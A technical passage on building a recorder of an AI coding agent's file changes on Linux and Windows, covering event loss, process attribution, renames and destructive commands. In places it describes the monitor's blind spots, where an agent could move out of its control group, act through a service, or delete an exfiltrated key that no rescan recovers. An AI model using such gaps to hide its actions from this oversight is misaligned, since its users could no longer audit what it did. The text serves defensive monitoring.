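A milder form had come up two years earlier in a report from an automated kernel tester, syzbot (2024), in *[syzbot] [fs?] KCSAN*. When one program added a watch, the kernel could briefly set the combined mask to zero, and another program could then miss an event. Kara (2024), in *[PATCH AUTOSEL 6.11 13/16] fsnotify* fixed this by storing the new mask in a single step. In the discussion of the report, Goldstein added that the kernel's quick check has always allowed missed events just after a program adds a watch.

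Both races occur while programs are changing their watches, so the harness should set up all its watches, write to a scratch file, and start the agent's command only after the `IN_MODIFY` event arrives. inotify has a separate mask for each directory, so this test does not confirm that the watches work on all 60,000 directories of a large project. The harness can check all of the directories only by comparing the files after the command.

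### Recovering by rescan

After an overflow, the Linux man-pages suggest a simple but possibly expensive remedy: close the inotify instance, discard the stored state, and build everything again. This suits a search index. A recorder of an agent's actions should keep the old instance, because closing it also throws away unread events that may be the only record of a deleted file. It can rescan as follows:

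1. Read the overflow event and log the time.
2. Walk the workspace, adding a watch to each directory before listing it.
3. Compare every entry with the stored listing: name, inode number, size and a checksum of the contents.
4. Read the events that arrived during the walk, and check again every file they name.
5. If there is another overflow event among them, start again.

Step 2 is necessary because directories may have been created in the lost events. Without new inotify watches, changes inside those directories would go unrecorded for the rest of the session. A fanotify filesystem mark still covers them, but the recorder needs the walk to fill in its table of handles and paths. In step 3, a checksum is safer than a modification time because a program can set a file's modification time to any value.

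On Windows, if NTFS has deleted old records but the journal identifier is unchanged, a recorder can scan the Master File Table for files whose stored USN is at least as high as the one it saved before the command. This finds every surviving file with a journal record since then, without checksums. To find deleted files, the recorder needs its earlier listing. If somebody deleted the journal, the stored USNs are gone too, and the recorder has to do a full comparison.

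On either system, a rescan restores the present state of the workspace. The table shows what it would find if all the events from a command had been lost:

| What the command did | What the rescan finds | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Created `tmp.key`, sent it to a server and deleted it | No such file | The whole episode |
| Emptied `notes.txt`, then wrote new text | The new text | That the file was empty for a time |
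| Edited `app.py`, ran it, then restored the old text | The same contents as before | The version that ran |
| Deleted `build`, then made it again | A directory with a new inode number | When this happened, and any files that existed only in between |

The rescan also doesn't show the order of the changes or which process made them. If a file differs from the baseline, the agent, Ana's editor or both may have changed it. The recorder should label these changes as found by a rescan and give the period in which they could have happened, from the last reliable event to when it examined the file.

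### Is a correct recursive monitor possible?

Andy Wingo argues on wingolog that inotify cannot support a correct recursive monitor. He starts from the same manual page that recommends checking and rebuilding, but he wanted a history of what other processes create and delete. The manual describes a stored copy of the filesystem's state, which a program can repair by rebuilding it.

Wingo's objections are manageable when tracking the state. After an overflow, the monitor rescans. If a name in an event no longer exists when the monitor looks, the monitor records its absence, and a later event or scan picks up whatever replaced it. A scan can miss a file if a running command moves it from a directory the monitor has not listed yet into one it has already listed, but the watch on the second directory then reports the arrival. Once the command stops changing files and the monitor has processed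 the remaining events, its copy should match the workspace, provided no events were lost silently.

Git's monitor forces a resynchronisation when it sees the first half of a rename but the second half never arrives. It needs to know only which files might have changed, so a false alarm just causes an extra check. Tarjan's tests create nested directories in quick succession to provoke the race between scanning a new directory and reading its events.

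Wingo's conclusion holds for a history of file changes. The overflow objection is decisive because inotify never makes a program wait for the monitor to catch up, and no rescan can recover `tmp.key`. A harness that pauses the command when the queue grows makes overflow less likely, but the monitor can still miss events in new directories. A fanotify filesystem mark fixes that problem, but the queue can still overflow, events can still be merged, and fanotify never reports some changes.

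The manual tells programs to rebuild when they detect an inconsistency, but they have no reason to look for one when events are lost silently. Even a monitor that tracks only state therefore cannot rely on overflow events alone. After each command whose result matters, the harness should wait for the command's processes to exit and then compare the whole workspace with the baseline, including files for which the feed contains no events.

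## Telling the agent's changes from everyone else's

Suppose Ana keeps working in `shop` while the agent runs a script there. Her editor starts a formatter whenever she saves, and a build server regenerates web pages when their data changes. The agent's script starts at 10:00:00 and ends at 10:00:20:

| Time | Process | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:03 | `sed`, run by the agent's script | Rewrites `data/prices.csv` |
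| 10:00:04 | Build server | Regenerates `build/catalog.html` from the new prices |
| 10:00:06 | `rm`, run by the agent's script | Deletes `notes.txt` |
| 10:00:09 | Ana's editor | Saves `app.py` |
| 10:00:10 | Formatter | Reformats `app.py` |
| 10:00:25 | A job that the agent's script left running | Writes `data/report.csv` |

The agent's script made three of these changes directly and caused the build server's change indirectly. The other two are Ana's.

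### What each feed records about the author

An inotify event doesn't identify the process or user that made a change. If a user's editor and the agent's script write to the same file one after the other, the kernel may even merge both writes into a single `IN_MODIFY` event.

A fanotify event includes the ID of the process responsible, or of the thread if the recorder sets `FAN_REPORT_TID`. The kernel merges events only when they come from the same process, so each event records the actions of a single process. A recorder without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` gets 0 as the ID of every process except itself. Goldstein chose this so that ordinary users could recognise their own events without learning other processes' IDs. The original check requires the capability on the host, so a recorder that has it only inside a container should test whether it receives other processes' IDs.

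The Windows change journal doesn't record a process or user, but two of its fields are easy to misread. `SecurityId` refers to the security settings of the file, not to the account that changed it. Microsoft defines four labels for `SourceInfo`:

| Label (after `USN_SOURCE_`) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `DATA_MANAGEMENT` | The operating system moved data, for example from remote storage, without altering it |
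| `AUXILIARY_DATA` | A program such as a virus scanner added private data to the file |
| `REPLICATION_MANAGEMENT` | A program matched the file to a copy on another member of a replica set |
| `CLIENT_REPLICATION_MANAGEMENT` | A program matched the file to its copy in the cloud |

The labels exist so that other programs can skip the labelled changes. A cloud label is a reason to doubt that the agent made a change. Most programs never set a label, so a missing one isn't evidence that the agent made the change. A label also doesn't carry over to the file's next record unless the thread making the next change sets it too.

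### From a process number to the agent

Suppose a fanotify event shows that process 4127 deleted `notes.txt`. While that process exists, the recorder can look under `/proc/4127` and see that it is running `rm`. Ana runs `rm` too, so the program's name doesn't show whether the agent deleted the file. Three other facts can connect the process to the agent.

**Parent processes.** `/proc/4127/status` contains the parent's process ID. The recorder can follow these IDs upwards and may find that a shell started `rm` and that the agent's harness started the shell. The chain breaks when a process in the middle exits, because Linux then gives its children a new parent, often process 1. This is how the job that writes `report.csv` at 10:00:25 lost its link to the harness.

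**Control groups.** A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes that Linux manages together, for instance to limit their memory. New processes start in their parent's group and stay there when the parent exits, so the leftover job still belongs to the agent's group. The harness can give each command a group of its own:

```
systemd-run --user --scope --unit=agent-17 ./update-prices.sh
```

This also shows which of the agent's commands made a change. But a process with enough rights can move to another group, and an agent running under Ana's account can also have her service manager start a program outside the group.

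A container usually has its own **process namespace** with its own numbering, so the same `rm` may be process 37 inside the container and 4127 on the host. fanotify reports the number from the recorder's namespace. A process can't leave its namespace for the host's, so the namespace is better evidence than a control group if the agent might try to hide. But it doesn't distinguish the agent's commands from each other or from anything Ana starts in the same container.

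The harness's own process carries out the agent's `Write` and `Edit` calls, so a change made by the harness is the agent's work even though it doesn't come from a shell command. If the harness runs inside an editor, however, its edits and Ana's typing may come from the same process.

### Commands that exit too soon

All these lookups need the process to exist, and `rm` typically finishes within milliseconds:

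1. The shell starts `rm` as process 4127.
2. `rm` deletes `notes.txt`, and the kernel queues an event with the number 4127.
3. `rm` exits. The shell collects its exit code, which Linux calls reaping, and the kernel frees the number.
4. The recorder reads the event and looks for `/proc/4127`, which no longer exists.

Worse, the number may already belong to another process at step 4. Linux assigns process numbers in order and starts again from the bottom when it reaches a limit, commonly 32,768 or 4,194,304. A build that starts 1,000 processes a second uses up the smaller range in 33 seconds and the larger one in 70 minutes. A recorder that is far behind could then attribute the agent's deletion to Ana's editor.

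One solution is to record processes as they start. fsmon, an open-source monitor that needs root rights, combines fanotify with a second kernel feed that reports when processes start, run a new program or exit. It keeps each process in a table for 10 minutes by default, so it can still identify an `rm` that has already exited. A user can tell it to follow a named program and all its descendants. Its documentation gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent, with this chain of ancestors in the log:

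```
102|touch|root;101|sh|root;100|openclaw|root;1|systemd|root
```

According to its documentation, the project can attribute even short-lived commands such as `touch` and `rm`, but the documentation doesn't include a test of how often it succeeds. The sample log is only an illustration, since it attributes a file to the web server nginx although the example creates that file with `echo` in a terminal. The two feeds also arrive separately and fanotify events have no timestamp, so if two processes have used the number 4127 recently, the table may not show which of them made the change.

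A recorder can also use `FAN_OPEN_EXEC_PERM`, which makes the kernel wait for the recorder's permission before a process opens a program file to run it. The recorder can note the process ID, parent and control group, then allow the program to start. fanotify doesn't permit this in a group that reports file handles, so the recorder needs a second fanotify group in addition to the one it uses to record changes. Every program on the marked filesystem starts slightly more slowly, and none can start if the recorder hangs. This method also misses changes that a shell makes itself, such as `> notes.txt`, unless the recorder has already noted the shell.

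### What a pidfd adds

A pidfd is a file descriptor that refers to one process and never to a later process that reuses its PID. If the recorder sets `FAN_REPORT_PIDFD`, available since Linux 5.15, each event includes a pidfd for the process that caused it. According to Bobrowski, who added the flag, only listeners with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` may use it.

A pidfd solves the problem of reused process numbers for a process that still exists. The recorder reads the process's details from `/proc/4127`, then checks through the pidfd that the process has not been reaped. If it hasn't, the number belonged to the same process throughout, and the details are correct. The recorder must close each pidfd afterwards, or it will soon reach its limit on open files during a busy build.

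A pidfd did not originally help with `rm`. According to Linux man-pages, the kernel creates the pidfd when the recorder reads the event, not when the process makes the change. If the process has exited by then, the event contains `FAN_NOPIDFD` instead, which indicates that the PID is unreliable but does not identify the process that deleted the file.

### The change in Linux 7.2

Brauner (2025), in *pidfs*, proposed that the kernel keep a process's exit code and control group ID after the process is reaped, because programs such as systemd's journal often receive a pidfd too late to look up anything else. Torvalds, in *Merge tag 'vfs-6.15-rc1.pidfs'*, merged this change into Linux 6.15. However, fanotify still did not create pidfds for reaped processes.

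In May 2026, Brauner suggested removing that refusal. A contributor who signs as AnonymeMeow tried it and found that fanotify usually still couldn't provide a pidfd. The kernel keeps exit information only for processes it has registered, and it can't register a process that has already been reaped. AnonymeMeow's final version therefore registers the process when the kernel creates the event, while the process is still running.

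Goldstein worried that the new behaviour might break existing programs, and suggested limiting it to recorders that also request thread numbers. Brauner and Kara preferred to enable it for everyone and revert it if a real program broke, so a recorder on a new kernel can no longer treat `FAN_NOPIDFD` as the normal sign that a process has exited.

The Linux kernel log dates the merge to 16 June 2026 and lists no revert up to 5 August. Linux 7.2 came out on 16 August, according to Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling* (2026). On 25 August, Vorel (2026) wrote in *fanotify21* about a rewrite of a kernel test that had relied on the old behaviour. Ubuntu users may get the change in version 26.10, since Canonical's *Announcing 7.2 Kernel for Ubuntu 26.10 Stonking Stingray* named Linux 7.2 as the target for that release. Manual pages from before June 2026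 still describe the old behaviour. To test for the new behaviour, a recorder can start a child process that creates a scratch file and exits, reap the child, and only then read the event.

The pidfd of a reaped process gives access to much less information than that of a running one. The function that answers such requests in the Linux kernel source returns the following:

| Information | Running process | Reaped process |
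|---|---|---|
| Process number and parent's number | Yes | No |
| User and group IDs | Yes | No |
| Control group ID | Yes | Yes |
| Exit code | No | Yes |

The event itself still contains the process number. The program's name and command line are gone, because the recorder would have to read them from `/proc`. The control group ID is therefore the most useful item for attribution:

1. Before the command starts, the harness creates a control group for it and saves the group's ID, which on 64-bit systems is the inode number of the group's directory under `/sys/fs/cgroup`.
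2. The agent's script runs in that group, and its `rm` deletes `notes.txt` and exits.
3. The recorder reads the event and sends the request `PIDFD_GET_INFO` through the pidfd. It has to ask for exit information explicitly, or the request fails with `ESRCH`.
4. The kernel returns the exit code and a control group ID. If the ID matches the saved one, a process in the agent's group deleted the file.

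Each command must have its own group. If the agent and Ana's terminal shared one, the group ID would not distinguish them, and the parent, which could have, is no longer available.

The recorder can also tell which events came from the same process. On 64-bit systems, all pidfds for a process have the same inode number, which is different for each process. If two events have the process number 4127 but different pidfd inode numbers, the recorder can tell that they came from different processes, even after both have exited.

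A recorder can identify only processes in its own PID namespace and the namespaces below it. Requests to the kernel about any other process fail, and fanotify provides no pidfd for it. A recorder inside the agent's container therefore can't identify Ana's editor on the host, but one running on the host can identify both the editor and the agent.

### When the feed doesn't identify the process

With inotify, unprivileged fanotify or the USN journal, Ana has to arrange the work so that a change's location, owner or time suggests the agent made it.

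**A workspace that only the agent writes to.** The agent works in a copy of the project, and Ana reviews the result before merging it into her own. If nothing else writes to the copy, every change in it is the agent's. But the formatter may rewrite a file if Ana opens the copy in her editor, and a cloud sync client or a job from an earlier session can also write there. The agent can still damage other directories, for example by running a script that has the path to Ana's project, `/home/ana/shop`, written into it. A Git worktree gives the agent its own set of files but shares the repository's history with Ana, so she and the agent still write to the same repository data. A container that can reach only the copy prevents most of these problems.

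If the agent runs under **a separate user account**, such as `agent`, the files it creates belong to that user, so the recorder can check a new file's owner without knowing which process made it. But editing a file in place doesn't change its owner, so `prices.csv` would still belong to Ana after the agent appended a line to it. A deleted file has no owner left to check, and commands run with `sudo` create files that belong to root. The account is more useful for enforcing isolation, because if only `agent` and the administrator may write to the workspace, Ana's editor cannot add changes by accident.

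The harness needs the least preparation if it attributes every change between the command's start and end to the agent. With inotify, it can create one scratch file before the command and another after it, then include every event between the two. On Windows, it can include every record between the two saved USNs.

In the example, this method attributes all five changes before 10:00:20 to the agent, although two are Ana's. It also misses `report.csv`, which the leftover job wrote five seconds after the script ended. Waiting for background jobs to finish would catch that file but also include more of Ana's edits. In the Windows journal, a late close record can also place an earlier write inside the period.

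Ana can reduce these errors by closing her editor and pausing the build server while the command runs. She can also record the workspace for a few minutes without the agent to find out what else writes there. If nothing does, it's more plausible that the agent made the changes recorded later, but a sync client could still start during the command.

### Services that act for the agent

The build server wrote `catalog.html` because the agent changed the prices. The process ID from fanotify and the control group both correctly identify the server, but neither shows that the agent caused the change. Counting every change between the start and end of the agent's run would have included the file, but only because the server wrote it before the run ended.

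The agent can also request work directly from a service. When it runs `docker run -v /home/ana/shop:/src`, the `docker` command sends a request to a background service, which starts the container. The container's processes can then delete files in `shop`, but these processes are not descendants of the agent's shell and don't belong to its control group. A filter that keeps only changes made by the agent's processes would discard those deletions.

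The opposite mistake can happen with Gradle, a build tool that leaves a background process running to speed up later builds. If the agent starts the first build, that process starts in the agent's control group. When Ana runs a build an hour later, Gradle may reuse the process, and her build output then appears under the agent's group. Gradle's `--no-daemon` option avoids this.

For these reasons, the recorder should keep workspace changes by other processes and label them with the process or service it found. Ana can then compare them with the agent's command log. If the agent ran `docker run` just before a container deleted a series of files, that is good evidence that the command caused the deletions. The connection is more certain if the build server and similar services run inside the agent's container and that container has no access to Ana's own services, because changes by those services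 then come from the agent's process namespace, while Ana's editor remains outside it.

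## Reconstructing renames and moves

A rename doesn't change a file's contents, but it matters more to a recorder than most changes because later events on the same file or directory belong under the new name. If the agent renames the directory `data` to `input` and the recorder misinterprets the events, its log can show one directory deleted, an unrelated one created, and edits at paths that no longer exist.

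### Matching the two halves in inotify

For each rename, the Linux kernel generates a new cookie number and raises events in a fixed order, defined in *include/linux/fsnotify.h*. It first sends `IN_MOVED_FROM` for the old directory, then `IN_MOVED_TO` for the new one, both with the same cookie. If the moved file or directory has its own watch, `IN_MOVE_SELF` follows.

A recorder that reads events as they arrive can handle them like this:

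1. On `IN_MOVED_FROM`, it stores the cookie, the watch descriptor and the old name.
2. It keeps reading for a short time. If an `IN_MOVED_TO` with the same cookie arrives, it logs a rename.
3. If the time runs out, it concludes that the file left the workspace.
4. If it reads an `IN_MOVED_TO` with a cookie it hasn't stored, it concludes that the file came from outside.

The two halves of a rename are usually next to each other, but Linux man-pages warn that events caused by other processes can come between them. The first half can also be the last event that fits in the buffer. The manual recommends a small timeout for reading the second half but doesn't give a figure, and libraries differ widely. GNOME's *inotify*, part of the GLib library, delays an event by at most 10 milliseconds and holds at most 100 events at a time. The Python library watchdog waits half a second, which is a noticeable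 delay in a file manager but doesn't matter for a log that Ana reads after the command.

### The 2014 exchange between Kerrisk and Kara

In *Things I wish I'd known about Inotify* (April 2014), Michael Kerrisk, who maintained the Linux man-pages, asked kernel developers to check the manual's draft advice on renames. He described matching a rename's two events, `IN_MOVED_FROM` and `IN_MOVED_TO`, as inherently racy. Jan Kara replied that the cookie the two events share exists for this purpose and is unique at least within one inotify instance. Cookies were then unique across the whole system, but Kara didn't want to promise that, so a recorder should keep all its watches in one instance.

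Kerrisk answered that a cookie identifies the second half of a rename but doesn't show whether there will be one, or how many other events will come first. The kernel could remove the doubt by queueing both halves together. Kara looked at the code again and found that its whole design assumes a single inode to notify. Queueing the halves together would mean handling two inodes and working out whether the same listener watches both, which is complex. The alternative, locking the entire notification system during every rename, is slow.

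Kerrisk and Kara then disagreed about how serious this is for programs. In Kara's worst case, a program detects one file leaving the watched area and another arriving, and has to inspect the arrival. Kerrisk thought the consequences were much worse. A program that treats a directory as having left will probably remove the watches on it. When the second half of the rename arrives, the program adds new watches, which get different watch descriptors. Any unread events still have the old descriptors, so the program can't connect them to a path.

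Kara replied that the program loses only what happened inside the moved directory, which it has to rescan anyway because it treats the directory as having come from outside. Kara said that matching should be acceptable if it worked 99.9% of the time. Kerrisk agreed and admitted overstating the point, but had been trying to write a program to track every event in a tree, and the races had made that basically impossible.

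In July, Kerrisk (2014) asked whether the second event of an inotify rename, IN_MOVED_TO, is certain to be in the queue once a program has read the first, IN_MOVED_FROM. Kara said it isn't, and Kerrisk found the same in his own experiments. This is why the manual recommends using a timeout when waiting for the second event.

Kara's answer is good enough for a search index, but a recorder of an agent's actions has Kerrisk's problem. The recorder can avoid most of this problem by keeping the watches when a directory seems to leave, because their descriptors stay valid wherever the directory moves. If the recorder later adds a watch at `shop/input` and gets back descriptor 2, it can identify the directory as the old `data` without the cookie.

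The recorder can also postpone its final decision until the command's processes have exited and it has read everything up to its second scratch file. The kernel raises both events before the rename call returns, so a half that is still missing by then will not arrive, either because the other directory had no watch or because the queue overflowed. While the recorder is waiting for the second half, it doesn't know the directory's new path, so it may be late in adding watches to new subdirectories there.

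### One event in fanotify

Goldstein (2021, *Extend fanotify dirent events*) designed `FAN_RENAME` so that programs wouldn't have to join two events by cookie. The event has up to two records, each containing a directory's handle and a name. The record for the old entry has the type `FAN_EVENT_INFO_TYPE_OLD_DFID_NAME`, and the record for the new one has the type `FAN_EVENT_INFO_TYPE_NEW_DFID_NAME` (Goldstein, 2022, *fanotify man page updates for v5.17*). A further record contains the target's handle.

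With a filesystem mark, a rename event always includes both names. With marks on individual directories, it has only one name record if only one of the two directories is marked. As Goldstein points out, the record's type still shows whether the name is the old or the new one, so the listener doesn't have to wait to see whether a second event will arrive with the other name.

The older fanotify events, `FAN_MOVED_FROM` and `FAN_MOVED_TO`, are harder to pair than inotify's because fanotify's event structure has no cookie. To pair them, the recorder can look up the handle of whatever is now at the new name and compare it with the handle it stored for the old name.

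If a directory's ignore mask includes `FAN_RENAME`, the kernel reports no renames to or from that directory. The earlier example has this problem because its ignore mask for the browser cache covers the same events as the main mark. If the agent moved a file from that cache into `shop`, the recorder would miss the file's arrival. Leaving `FAN_RENAME` out of ignore masks avoids this, but the recorder then receives some unwanted events.

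### Two records in the change journal

Microsoft's *2.3.62.2 USN_RECORD_V2* specifies that a rename or move generates two records. The first has the flag `RENAME_OLD_NAME` and contains the old name and parent directory, and the second has the flag `RENAME_NEW_NAME` and contains the new ones. Both have the same file reference number, which is a more reliable way to match them than their position in the journal, because records about other files can come between them. A close record normally follows. In a 2008 Windows replication service log published by Microsoft, the close record has both the close flag and the new-name flag.

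The live alternative, `ReadDirectoryChangesW`, is less dependable for tracking renames. Raymond Chen (2026), in *Developing more confidence when tracking renames via ReadDirectoryChangesW*, notes that its documentation doesn't guarantee that old-name and new-name notifications are consecutive, or even paired. Chen recommends the newer `ReadDirectoryChangesExW`, which can add a file ID to each notification. The ID also helps with moves between directories, which Windows reports as a removal and an addition rather than a rename, according to Microsoft's *2.1.5.15.11 FileRenameInformation*.

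### One script in all three feeds

Suppose the agent runs this script in `shop`:

```
mv data input
echo "tea,4" >> input/prices.csv
sed -i 's/tea/chai/' input/prices.csv
```

The price list is inode 204, and its second name is `archive/prices-2025.csv`. The third command doesn't write to that inode, because `sed -i` renames a temporary file over the original. In this example, the temporary file gets inode 231.

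With watch 1 on `shop` and watch 2 on `data`, inotify reports the following, apart from attribute changes:

```
 1  wd 1  IN_MOVED_FROM, IN_ISDIR  cookie 71  data
 2  wd 1  IN_MOVED_TO, IN_ISDIR    cookie 71  input
 3  wd 2  IN_MOVE_SELF
 4  wd 2  IN_MODIFY                           prices.csv
 5  wd 2  IN_CLOSE_WRITE                      prices.csv
 6  wd 2  IN_CREATE                           sedK3f9Qa
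 7  wd 2  IN_MODIFY                           sedK3f9Qa
 8  wd 2  IN_CLOSE_WRITE                      sedK3f9Qa
 9  wd 2  IN_MOVED_FROM            cookie 72  sedK3f9Qa
10  wd 2  IN_MOVED_TO              cookie 72  prices.csv
```

After event 2, the recorder has to change the path for watch 2 from `shop/data` to `shop/input`. If `data` had subdirectories with their own watches, their paths would change too.

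A fanotify filesystem mark might produce the six events below, depending on which events the kernel merges. The numbers stand for the handles of those inodes, and the list again omits attribute changes to the temporary file.

```
1  FAN_RENAME, FAN_ONDIR        old:    200 "data"
                                new:    200 "input"
                                target: 203
2  FAN_MODIFY, FAN_CLOSE_WRITE  203 "prices.csv", file 204
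3  FAN_CREATE                   203 "sedK3f9Qa", target 231
4  FAN_MODIFY, FAN_CLOSE_WRITE  203 "sedK3f9Qa", file 231
5  FAN_RENAME                   old:    203 "sedK3f9Qa"
                                new:    203 "prices.csv"
                                target: 231
6  FAN_ATTRIB                   file 204
```

For the journal, suppose the Windows copy of the project also has two names for the price list, and the agent uses `ren` for the first step and a Windows build of GNU sed for the last. `shop` is 812-2, `data` is 820-1 and the price list is 821-3. The records are roughly these, in order of USN:

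```
    file    parent  name        reasons
 1  820-1   812-2   data        RENAME_OLD_NAME
 2  820-1   812-2   input       RENAME_NEW_NAME
 3  820-1   812-2   input       RENAME_NEW_NAME, CLOSE
 4  821-3   820-1   prices.csv  DATA_EXTEND
 5  821-3   820-1   prices.csv  DATA_EXTEND, CLOSE
 6  990-5   820-1   sedK3f9Qa   FILE_CREATE
 7  990-5   820-1   sedK3f9Qa   FILE_CREATE, DATA_EXTEND
 8  990-5   820-1   sedK3f9Qa   FILE_CREATE, DATA_EXTEND, CLOSE
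 9  821-3   820-1   prices.csv  HARD_LINK_CHANGE, CLOSE
10  990-5   820-1   sedK3f9Qa   RENAME_OLD_NAME
11  990-5   820-1   prices.csv  RENAME_NEW_NAME
12  990-5   820-1   prices.csv  RENAME_NEW_NAME, CLOSE
```

All three feeds contain enough to follow the names, but a reader that takes a shortcut gets some of them wrong:

| Shortcut | What the log shows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old path for watch 2 | An edit to `data/prices.csv` | An edit to `input/prices.csv` |
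| Treat the halves of a rename as separate events | `data` disappeared and a new directory `input` appeared | One directory changed its name |
| Look up the edited file's own identifier after the command | The line for tea went in through `archive/prices-2025.csv` | The script used `input/prices.csv` |
| Look up the temporary file's identifier after the command | A program created `input/prices.csv` | `sed` created `sedK3f9Qa`, which later took that name |
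| Discard events with temporary names | `sed` changed nothing | `sed` replaced the price list in `input` |

The third mistake occurs because inode 204 has only one name left at the end, the one in `archive`. The correct final mapping is:

| File or directory | Names before | Names after |
|---|---|---|
| Inode 203, the directory | `data` | `input` |
| Inode 204, the original price list | `data/prices.csv`, `archive/prices-2025.csv` | `archive/prices-2025.csv` |
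| Inode 231, the output of `sed` | None | `input/prices.csv` |

The two price lists are now separate files. The one in `archive` has the new line with "tea", because `echo` wrote to the shared inode, and the one in `input` has "chai". An inotify recorder has to take the number 204 from a listing it made before the command and look up 231 afterwards.

To arrive at this mapping, a recorder can apply every rename to its table of names and parent directories in three steps:

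1. Find the entry with the old directory and old name.
2. Check whether another entry already has the new directory and new name. If so, log that the rename replaced that file.
3. Give the first entry its new name and parent.

Readers of the log will usually want the last part of the example as one line, such as "`sed` edited `input/prices.csv` by replacing it". The recorder can produce that line whenever a file created during the command takes the name of an existing file, as long as it also keeps the original events.

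### When a rename replaces a file

The second step above is necessary because inotify may give no other sign that a rename has overwritten a file. When `mv draft.txt notes.txt` replaces an existing `notes.txt`, the old file's contents may be gone, but no `IN_DELETE` event appears, so a search of the log for deletions would miss it. The kernel's rename code reports only that the replaced file's link count has changed, and it reports this to watches on the file itself, not to watches on the directory.

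A recorder with a separate watch on `notes.txt` would get `IN_ATTRIB`, followed by `IN_DELETE_SELF` once no program had the file open, if it had no other name. With a fanotify filesystem mark, the change in link count appears as `FAN_ATTRIB` with the old file's handle, as in event 6 above. A change of permissions can also produce that event. Adding `FAN_DELETE_SELF` to the mark shows more clearly when the file itself is deleted.

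The Windows journal records the replacement more explicitly. If the replaced file has only one name, NTFS deletes the file, and the journal should show `FILE_DELETE`. If the file has other names, NTFS removes only the replaced one and writes `HARD_LINK_CHANGE` with `CLOSE`, as in record 9. Either way, this record comes before the rename records. For the same action, according to Microsoft's description, `ReadDirectoryChangesW` reports that a program removed `sedK3f9Qa` and modified `prices.csv`. That matches what a user would call an edit, but it doesn't show that `prices.csv` is now a different file.

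A replacement doesn't prove that the text changed. According to *2.2 Command-Line Options* in the GNU `sed` manual, `sed -i.bak` makes its backup whether or not the output differs from the input, so a pattern that matches nothing still produces renames. With `-i.bak`, `sed` first renames the original to `prices.csv.bak`, so inode 204 becomes the backup and inode 231 the current version.

On Windows, the file reference number is a better test than the creation time of whether a file is the original. When a file is renamed and another file soon takes its old name in the same directory, NTFS can give the second file the first one's creation time. Because of this feature, called tunnelling, a matching creation time doesn't prove that a file is the original.

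If `prices.csv` is a symbolic link to a file elsewhere, `sed -i` by default replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the linked file unchanged. The events look the same as those for an ordinary file, so the recorder needs a baseline showing that `prices.csv` was a link.

### Moves out of the workspace and onto other disks

If the agent moves `notes.txt` from `shop` to `archive`, an inotify recorder that watches only the workspace gets only `IN_MOVED_FROM`, so it can log that the file left but not where it went. A fanotify filesystem mark and the USN journal both include the new directory, provided the recorder doesn't filter it out. The recorder should therefore keep every rename where the old or new directory is in the workspace. This helps when a command sends files to the desktop's trash folder, because if that folder is on the same filesystem, the files are moved there by a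 rename and Ana can get them back.

Neither Linux nor Windows can rename a file from one filesystem to another (NTFS returns the error `STATUS_NOT_SAME_DEVICE`), so `mv` copies the file and deletes the original. If `/tmp` is a separate filesystem, `mv notes.txt /tmp/` produces an `IN_DELETE` event in `shop`, exactly as `rm notes.txt` would. Moving a file from `/tmp` into `shop` produces events for the creation of a new file, a write and a close. These events have no cookie, and the copy has a different inode from the original.

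To recognise such a move, a recorder needs a feed on both filesystems. With fanotify, the process ID helps match the two events, because a single `mv` process makes the copy and deletes the original. On Windows, the recorder has to compare names and times in two journals. Even a convincing match doesn't show that the file arrived intact. Unlike a rename, which can't damage a file's contents, a copy can be incomplete, as happened with the 110 legal documents. The recorder should compare the copy's checksum with the baseline before it logs a move.

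### Exchanges of two names

Linux can also exchange two names in one step. Recent versions of GNU `mv` offer this as `mv --exchange`, and an agent might use it to put a rewritten `app-new.py` in place of `app.py` while keeping the old version. Szeredi's *vfs*, which added the operation to the kernel, made it raise two ordinary move notifications, one in each direction. Each has its own cookie, and nothing marks the two as an exchange.

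The three-step method above fails here. It concludes from the first rename that `app-new.py` replaced `app.py`, and from the second that the same file moved back. That would be correct for two separate moves, which give the same names in the same order. Suppose `app.py` is inode 201 and `app-new.py` is inode 240:

| | `mv --exchange app-new.py app.py` | `mv app-new.py app.py`, then `mv app.py app-new.py` |
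|---|---|---|
| inotify, first pair | `app-new.py` to `app.py` | `app-new.py` to `app.py` |
| inotify, second pair | `app.py` to `app-new.py` | `app.py` to `app-new.py` |
| Target in the second fanotify event | 201 | 240 |
| Result | Both files exist, with their names exchanged | The original `app.py` is gone |

With fanotify, the recorder can compare the target's handle in each event with its table. With inotify, the recorder has to look at the files. If `app.py` still exists after the command and no later event explains why, the two moves were an exchange. The rename operation that Microsoft describes has no exchange option, so a Windows program has to use a third, temporary name, and the journal then shows three ordinary renames.

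### Hard links

When a command runs `ln notes.txt copy.txt`, inotify reports `IN_CREATE` for `copy.txt`, as it would for a new file, although the command only adds a hard link to an existing one. fanotify's creation event includes the linked file's handle, which the recorder already has under `notes.txt`. The Windows journal records `HARD_LINK_CHANGE` instead of `FILE_CREATE`.

A script can rename a file without causing a rename event. Running `ln notes.txt old.txt` and then `rm notes.txt` has the same result as `mv notes.txt old.txt`, but an inotify log shows a new file and a deletion, and a reader might conclude that the original text was lost. The handle or file reference number shows that the file survived under another name.

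If a script calls Python's `os.rename` on two hard links to the same file, such as `data/prices.csv` and `archive/prices-2025.csv`, Linux reports success but leaves both names in place and generates no event. On Windows, the corresponding operation removes the first name and keeps the second. Someone comparing a Linux feed with the agent's command log may suspect a lost event, so the link count is worth checking before starting a rescan.

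## What the feeds show of truncated, overwritten and deleted files

A recorder can follow a file through a rename because the contents survive. When a command truncates, overwrites or deletes a file, the old contents are usually gone, and no event or journal record includes them. Deleting 200 photographs of 500 KB each destroys 100 MB of data. inotify reports this in about 6 KB of events, and the Windows change journal in about 16 KB of records. Both hold only names, numbers and flags.

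fanotify seems to offer more, because in its default mode an event contains an open file descriptor through which the recorder can read the file. But an ordinary event arrives after the change, so the recorder reads the new contents. None of the three feeds can undo a destructive change by itself, although fanotify has a second type of event that lets a recorder copy some files first.

### Four destructive commands

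Suppose `shop` also contains a configuration file, `settings.ini` (800 bytes), a log, `server.log` (5,000 bytes), a data file, `stock.dat` (4,096 bytes), and a directory, `images`, with 200 photographs. The agent runs this script:

```
> settings.ini
truncate -s 100 server.log
dd if=/dev/zero of=stock.dat bs=4096 count=1 conv=notrunc
rm -r images
```

The first line empties the configuration file, because the shell truncates the target of a redirection when opening it. The second keeps only the first 100 bytes of the log. The third writes zeros over the whole data file without changing its length, and the last deletes the photographs.

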